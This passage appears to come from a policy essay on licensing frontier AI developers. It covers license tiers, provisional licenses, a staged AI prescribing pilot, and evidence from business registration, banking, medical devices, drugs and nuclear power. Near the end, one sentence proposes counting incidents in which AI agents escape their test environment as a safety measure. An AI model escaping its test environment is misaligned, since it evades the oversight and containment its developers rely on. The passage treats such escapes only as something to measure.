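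Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models, because outsiders find problems that a developer misses. A strict license could stop some of this work, particularly if it prevented the release of model weights that researchers study. The authority could offset part of this loss by requiring license holders to give independent researchers access to their models, with legal protection for those who report flaws. This would arguably give outsiders more access to closed models than they have now, but it would not replace published weights, because the company would still control what researchers could see and change.

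Regulatory capture is the tendency of an agency to end up serving the industry it oversees. Brookings gives the example of American broadcasting licenses, which came with conditions meant to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices. Broadcasters used the economic power the licenses gave them to gain political power, and gradually got the conditions weakened or removed. *What Is the Objective of Professional Licensing?* found signs of something similar among American lawyers, where the boards that decide who may practice seem to give lawyers' salaries a large weight compared with the welfare of society.

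Defenders of AI licensing can reply that radio frequencies are scarce, so giving one to a station keeps others off it. An AI authority would have no reason to limit the number of licenses. But a legislature would have to rule out such a limit by entitling every applicant that meets the published criteria to a license. It should also keep existing license holders from voting on the criteria, and let a competition regulator challenge any criteria that burden newcomers without making AI noticeably safer.

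Companies can capture any regulator, including the standard-setting agency that Brookings prefers to a licensing authority. Capture is more dangerous under licensing, because a company that captures the authority can keep its competitors out altogether. This is a reason to license as few activities as possible, even if the first officials would be honest and competent.

### Tiers and exemptions

The admission rule can require different evidence from different applicants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into classes by risk. Companies can sell the lowest-risk devices under general rules, but need approval before selling the riskiest. A tiered AI license could similarly let a company train moderately capable models after a quick check of its security, but require independent tests before it released a model with advanced hacking skills.

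Tiers work well if the authority can put a company in the right one. A company has a strong incentive to argue that its model belongs in a lower tier, and changes after release can move a model up a tier. The company should therefore have to retest the model after major changes and stop offering it if it moves into a tier the license doesn't cover.

Small size justifies exempting a company only if it also makes the possible harm small. That is often true of a company that sells a harmless application, but not of one with a copy of a dangerous model. Suppose a startup would bring a benefit of $50 million but could still cause an expected loss of $20 billion if it were unsafe. The limit then falls from 4.8% to 0.25%, so the authority should be much stricter with the startup than with a large developer.

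Malgieri and Pasquale suggest applying licenses first to the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people, and only gradually to others. But they prefer giving small firms lighter duties over exempting them completely, because a startup that scores students or sorts people by their biometric data can do serious damage.

A size threshold can also miss the newest danger. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licenses for dominant online platforms, which their bill defined by users and sales. OpenAI had few users before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so that kind of license would not have subjected it to review before the launch. A government that wants more startups in the market would do better to pay part of their application costs than to exempt them from the safety test.

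### Provisional licenses

A provisional license lets a company start on a small scale while the authority collects evidence. Take the applicant with a clean record and a 6.9% chance of being unsafe, and let it run a trial that carries 5% of the full license's benefits and harms. On average the trial would cost society:

5% × (6.9% × $20 billion − 93.1% × $1 billion) = about $22 million

Suppose 95% of safe companies and 30% of unsafe ones pass the trial, as with the earlier test. If the authority gives a full license only to those that pass, the gain from the remaining 95% of the license averages about $450 million per applicant. The trial is well worth its cost, even though the authority should refuse the same applicant a full license without a trial.

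The calculation holds only if the harm shrinks in proportion to the trial. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will hurt about a twentieth as many people if it has a twentieth as many users. But a thief who steals the weights during the trial gets the whole model, and one determined terrorist among a few thousand testers could cause the full catastrophe. If the trial carried the full $20 billion loss and only 5% of the benefit, it would cost about $1.3 billion on average, far more than it could bring in. A provisional license for a dangerous model should therefore limit only the number of users and the range of uses at first, and require full security and careful checks on the testers from the first day.

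Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a staged pilot of AI prescribing. The AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but it can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physician review loosens as the number of patients grows.

| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
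| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The thresholds are reasonable for acne. If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients with none, it is probably below 0.6%. A rash from the wrong cream is unpleasant but treatable, and the doctor can correct a mistake at the next visit. Five hundred patients would be far too few for a drug that kills one person in 5,000.

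A licensing law for AI companies could copy the pilot's structure but should base the stages on the possible harm. A patient count measures only how long a system has run, so the law should also set a maximum error rate for moving up and send companies that exceed it back to the previous stage. For a frontier developer, the stages might be supervised internal use, a release to selected customers, and then a public service. Each stage would test something the one before could not, such as how the model responds to strangers trying to misuse it.

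An AI company should not have to restart the licensing process every time it improves its model. The FDA lets makers of medical AI include a plan for certain future changes in their application. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without applying again. An AI company could similarly get advance permission for routine updates that keep a model below agreed capability limits. Changes beyond those limits would need another review.

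Publishing a model's weights should be the last stage, if it is allowed at all, because it is the only stage at which the authority can no longer reduce the number of users or stop the service. A company that wants to publish weights should have to meet the standard for a full license, however well its earlier trials went.

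## Effects of entry licensing in banking, medicine and nuclear power

Frontier AI is too new for anyone to have measured how licensing affects it. Older industries have data, but their entry rules often changed at the same time as interest rates, technology or public opinion, so the effect of the rules is hard to isolate.

### Business registration in 85 countries

*The Regulation of Entry* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2002) counted the steps a new company had to complete in 1999 before it could legally open. Canada required two steps, which took two business days. The Dominican Republic required 21 steps, and Madagascar's process took 152 business days. On average, the process involved about ten steps, took 47 business days and cost 47% of annual income per person.

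Djankov and colleagues found that countries requiring more steps to start a company did not have better products or less pollution, which they should have if governments screen new companies to protect the public. After adjusting for income, these countries had fewer companies with certified quality management and more deaths from intestinal infections, and their water was no cleaner. They also had more corruption. Ten fewer steps went with an improvement in the corruption score about as large as the gap between Italy and France. This link was stronger in richer countries, which counts against the idea that poor countries had copied sensible rules and failed to enforce them.

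A comparison at a single date can't show that the steps caused the corruption, because corrupt officials may invent steps so that they can charge for skipping them. The study favors this second explanation.

The results are a weak guide to high-risk industries. The study's standard company has 5 to 50 employees and is exempt from all industry-specific rules, so the data exclude bank charters, drug trials and reactor licenses. The steps it does count are mostly things like registering for tax and visiting a notary, which are not meant to detect dangerous products. The findings are most relevant to schemes that would license thousands of small firms, such as ControlAI's application license, where officials would handle many routine requests and could easily do favors.

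### The fall in new American banks

From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened in the United States each year. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total. Many people blamed the drop on regulation, including the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and a 2009 decision by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to hold new banks to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

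Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, modeled which American counties would get a new bank each year, using interest rates, population, income, unemployment and residents' credit records. Their main sample has 46,619 observations, each covering one county in one year between 1999 and 2013. They then changed the economy and the post-2010 effect separately:

| Economic conditions | Post-2010 effect | Predicted new banks a year |
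|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 |
| 2013 | Off | 34 (75% fewer) |
| 2006 | On | 9 (94% fewer) |

The two percentages add up to more than 100 because low interest rates and new rules could each have put off the same founder. Together they leave about two new banks a year:

136 × 0.25 × 0.06 ≈ 2

The weak economy alone would therefore have caused about three-quarters of the fall, and in most other versions of the model, its share is between 61% and 86%. Low interest rates especially hurt new banks, which have no older loans still earning higher rates. Existing banks also stopped expanding into new areas at about the same time, although the rules for new banks didn't apply to them.

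The effect of regulation is much less certain. The "post-2010 effect" is a variable that switches on in 2010, so it also captures everything else that changed around then, including new fears about risk. Regulation alone might have deterred between none and about 94% of the founders.

Interest rates later rose above 5%, but new bank formation didn't recover. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, report an average of fewer than seven new banks a year from 2010 to 2024. Their model covers 1960 to 2023 and adds technology and population changes. They find that technology, measured by private spending on computers and software, had the largest effect. An increase of one standard deviation in this spending meant 88 fewer new banks a year, compared with 57 fewer for the same size of increase in opening capital and 34 fewer for pages of federal regulation.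 Online banking lets a large bank serve a distant town without opening a branch there, so the town no longer needs a bank of its own.

At 2023 levels, a typical cut in both capital and regulation would add 13 banks a year according to the article's main calculation, or five to six according to its conclusion. Both figures are far below the average of 185 a year between 1960 and 2006. But the model has only 64 yearly observations, and technology spending rose for most of that time, so its estimated effect could reflect other things that grew steadily, perhaps including the complexity of bank rules. The page count is also a crude measure of bank regulation because it covers rules for the whole economy.

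Bank rules probably discouraged some founders, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many. The same problem would arise with an AI license. If only four companies applied, the license might have kept others out, or those others might have been unable to afford the chips anyway.

### Entry limits and bank stability

In theory, limiting the number of banks could make them safer or more dangerous. A scarce license is valuable, so its owner has more to lose from a reckless loan. But a protected bank may become careless because no competitor will take its customers.

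Data that regulators in 107 countries gave the World Bank around 1999 show little benefit from limits on bank entry. Banks in countries with stricter entry requirements had slightly higher running costs. In several of the calculations, countries that restricted foreign banks were more likely to have had a major banking crisis.

Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine (2005), in *Bank Concentration and Fragility*, found that crises were less likely in countries where a few banks held most of the assets, and also in countries where the rules made competition easier. They suggest that concentrated systems are safer because their banks are larger and more diversified, which would explain both results. If so, keeping competitors out would add nothing to safety. The main weakness, according to NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises*, a summary of their earlier work, is that they had no data on how each country's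 rules changed over time. A government might also have tightened its rules because of a crisis.

Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) had a better design, because American states lifted their limits on bank branches at different times. Banks' costs and loan losses fell after a state opened its market. This is fairly good evidence against protecting existing banks, but the banks that expanded already had licenses, so it doesn't show what would happen if anyone could open a bank without an examination.

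The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reported in 2016 that 12.8% of the banks founded between 2000 and 2008 had failed, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. The new banks had all passed an entry examination, so close supervision in the first years, as under a provisional license, seems at least as important as the examination.

Frontier AI resembles banking in that both have economies of scale and a failure in either can harm people who were never customers. But loans and deposits are fairly stable products, so an examiner can compare a new bank with thousands of older ones, and banks fail often enough for economists to study the failures. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, which makes them easier to supervise but harder to study, and its technology changes much faster. Foreign competition is also a bigger problem in AI, because a developer abroad can serve American customers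 over the internet, while a small bank competes mostly with nearby banks.

### The first maker of a new device

The FDA approves medical products, not companies, so the evidence from medicine applies most directly to approving AI models. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first high-risk device of each type with later ones. Its sample has 847 approvals in 249 categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What’s the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

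The first company to make a new type of medical device waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than the companies that followed it, which implies waits of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for followers. Stern estimates that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because they have the least money to cover a long wait.

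The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. Waits became shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that the lack of an agreed procedure had slowed examiners and applicants. This is good evidence for publishing the criteria for an AI license before the first company applies.

Drugs show the opposite pattern, with earlier products getting faster approval than later ones. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports Stern's explanation that drugs are a fairly uniform category with decades of regulation behind them. AI models look more like devices in this respect. The study's main weakness is that it includes only devices the FDA eventually approved, as Stern (2013) acknowledged in an online discussion. It leaves out pioneers that gave up or failed, so it can't show how many useful devices never reached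 the market.

*Regulating the Innovators*, by the economist Parker Rogers, studies what happened when the FDA moved some types of medical device into a lower risk class with lighter requirements. Compared with other devices, these types attracted more new products and more new companies, especially small and inexperienced ones. Deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because lighter regulation left them more exposed to lawsuits.

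This is probably the best evidence from any industry that an entry rule can be too strict. But the FDA relaxed the rules for devices it already considered reasonably safe, so the result doesn't extend to the most dangerous ones. The explanation also depends on companies being able to pay damages, and AI developers could not pay for a large catastrophe.

### How much testing patients should want

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. American rules required more trial evidence than European ones, so European patients got new stents earlier but their doctors knew less about them. Grennan and Town used the difference in doctors' choices to estimate the value of the extra information. In their model, American policy was close to optimal, and they estimated that Europe could gain 20% from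 more testing before sale.

The study measures benefits to patients and companies with a model of the market, so the 20% figure depends on that model's assumptions. The study also covers a product with a single use, unlike a general-purpose AI model.

Testing a medical device takes time even when officials answer quickly. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trial took a median of three years for 27 devices that had received priority review. In Europe, stricter device rules have brought complaints about lost innovation, but until recently the evidence came largely from companies' own accounts, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review. The review describes a new economic model in which three more years of patent-like protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort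 for the European market by about 13%.

Extra patent years would help AI developers little, because their models become outdated within months. A three-month review would take up half the lead of a model that could lead the market for six months, but only 2.5% of the sales period of a drug that will sell for ten years.

### Drugs approved too early or too late

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, repeatedly asked for more evidence, and the FDA had still not approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. *Certified Safe* counts 17 births with these defects in the United States. One case can't establish an average effect,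 but Kelsey's persistence plainly prevented a great deal of harm.

Congress responded by giving the FDA 180 days to review each new drug and requiring proof that new drugs work. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. Discoveries might have been slowing anyway, so Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require the same proof. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain during the 1960s. Britain's fall presumably reflects causes common to both countries, which leaves a factor of about two attributable to the American law. But Britain had introduced safety checks of its own, which may have contributed to its fall.

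The new requirement also removed many drugs that did not work from the market. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products from the period when companies had to show only safety, and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Studies that count only new drugs do not measure this benefit.

A later reform lets researchers compare the two errors directly. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of patients' lives. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons was 56,000 years lost. The lowest estimate of the benefit is 2.5 times that limit, but the limit leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

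The deadlines may also have done harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline than among other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, and difficult drugs may take until the deadline anyway. Still, it would be sensible to let an AI authority extend a review for a stated reason, because an examiner who runs out of time may otherwise approve a model without finishing the tests.

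Approving an unsafe product can do great harm. FDA researcher David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States during its five years on sale. The FDA had approved the drug after trials that were too small and short to settle whether it raised the risk of heart disease.

How strict the FDA should be also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm of approving a useless drug with that of rejecting a good one. The usual standard allows about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They found this standard far too strict for some deadly cancers, where a chance above 20% would be better for patients, and too lenient for some milder illnesses. The result depends on the estimates of harm, as it does with the admission rule for AI companies.

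The applicant's identity may also matter. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, found that review times depended on the company as well as the drug. It is hard to tell how much of this is an advantage of experience, because companies that apply often may also write better applications. Carpenter (2004) used a model to show that older and larger producers can get better treatment even from a regulator that no company has captured. So if an AI authority approved Google faster than a startup, that alone wouldn't prove favoritism, but the startup would still be at a disadvantage.

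In AI, as in medicine, the basic difficulty is that the producer knows more about the product than the buyer does. Otherwise the comparison is poor. A pill stays the same after approval, doctors report many of its side effects, and inspectors can visit the factories that make it. Customs officers can stop unapproved drugs at the border much more easily than anyone can stop a download of model weights. Drug technology also changes slowly enough that a three-year trial is still useful when it ends.

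### Nuclear construction costs

In 1990 the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly changing safety rules had quadrupled the cost of American reactors. Critics of nuclear regulation often cite this figure, but Cohen attributed nearly all of the increase to the rules. Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of high construction costs.

Komanoff (1981) used coal plants for comparison, because they needed similar workers and materials. During the 1970s the cost of a new reactor, per unit of capacity and after inflation, rose by 142% while that of a new coal plant rose by 68%. Reactors therefore became about 44% more expensive relative to coal plants:

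2.42 ÷ 1.68 = 1.44

This removes some of the causes common to both, but new pollution rules had also made coal plants more expensive, so the 44% could understate the effect of regulation. It could also overstate the effect, because some reactor builders were inexperienced.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell. All seven countries licensed their reactors, so licensing alone does not make costs soar. However, the figures exclude interest during construction, which slow licensing greatly increases. South Korean investigators also discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

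Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that over half of the increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. Some of the soft costs probably come from regulation too, because a rule that requires more inspections also requires more supervisors.

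The timing of approval also matters. American reactors used to need a construction permit and then a separate operating license. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially, largely because local governments refused to take part in its evacuation plan. Congress and the regulator later allowed a single license, issued before construction, to cover both stages. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received this combined license in 2012 but still opened about seven years late, at more than twice the original price. A single early license protects a developer from being denied approval after the project is built, but it doesn't prevent mismanagement.

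The effect on entry is equally hard to isolate. American utilities canceled more than 100 reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulation was getting stricter, demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and borrowing had become expensive.

### Nuclear safety

There is no good estimate of how much licensing has improved nuclear safety, because no country has a comparable group of unlicensed reactors. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) found that the rate of accidents costing more than $20 million fell substantially after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, then settled at two or three per 1,000 years of reactor operation. American reactors also became more reliable after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s.

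Most of these American reactors already had licenses or permits before the accident. Their improvement probably came more from better training, new operating rules and inspections by an institute that the industry set up in 1979 than from the entry test. Licensing deserves some credit, because a company that might lose its license has a strong reason to follow the later rules.

A license does not guarantee safety. The Fukushima reactors in Japan were licensed when a tsunami disabled them in 2011, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the regulator and the company. Excessive caution about nuclear power can also kill people, because the coal plants that run instead pollute the air. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that replacing the power from reactors Germany closed after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They studied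 closures, but refusing to license a safe reactor could have the same result if a coal plant runs in its place.

Frontier AI is most like nuclear power in its risk of rare, very large disasters that harm outsiders. The largest training runs also need a small number of enormous sites. But reactor designs last for decades, while models change within months. Nuclear plants also face less foreign competition than AI companies do, because models can be downloaded from abroad.

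Nuclear engineers can also count smaller events between disasters, such as emergency shutdowns, as a useful measure. A possible equivalent for AI is the number of incidents in which agents escape their test environment, but these counts would be of little use unless developers reported the incidents in the same way.

### The evidence by industry

| Industry | What needs permission | Measured effect on entry | Measured effect on safety | Strength of evidence |
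|---|---|---|---|---|
| General business | Opening an ordinary company | Average wait of 47 business days; number of companies deterred unknown | No benefit found; more corruption | Broad, but weak on causes and on high-risk firms |
| US banking | Each new bank | Economy explains about 75% of the fall after 2008; share due to rules unclear | 12.8% of new banks failed despite passing | Good on the economy, weak on regulation |
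| Banking across countries | Banks, often with limits on foreign ones | Slightly higher running costs | No sign that entry limits prevent crises | Weak to moderate; few data over time |
| Drugs | Each drug for stated uses | Research output perhaps halved after 1962 | Removed many useless drugs; kept out thalidomide | Moderate; some useful comparisons |
| Medical devices | Each high-risk device | Pioneers wait 7.2 months longer; lighter rules bring in more firms | No measurable rise in injuries after rules eased for selected devices | Fairly strong, but not for the riskiest devices |
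| Nuclear power | Each plant, and its operators | Higher costs and canceled orders, with several causes | Fewer accidents over time; share due to licensing unknown | Moderate on costs, weak on safety |
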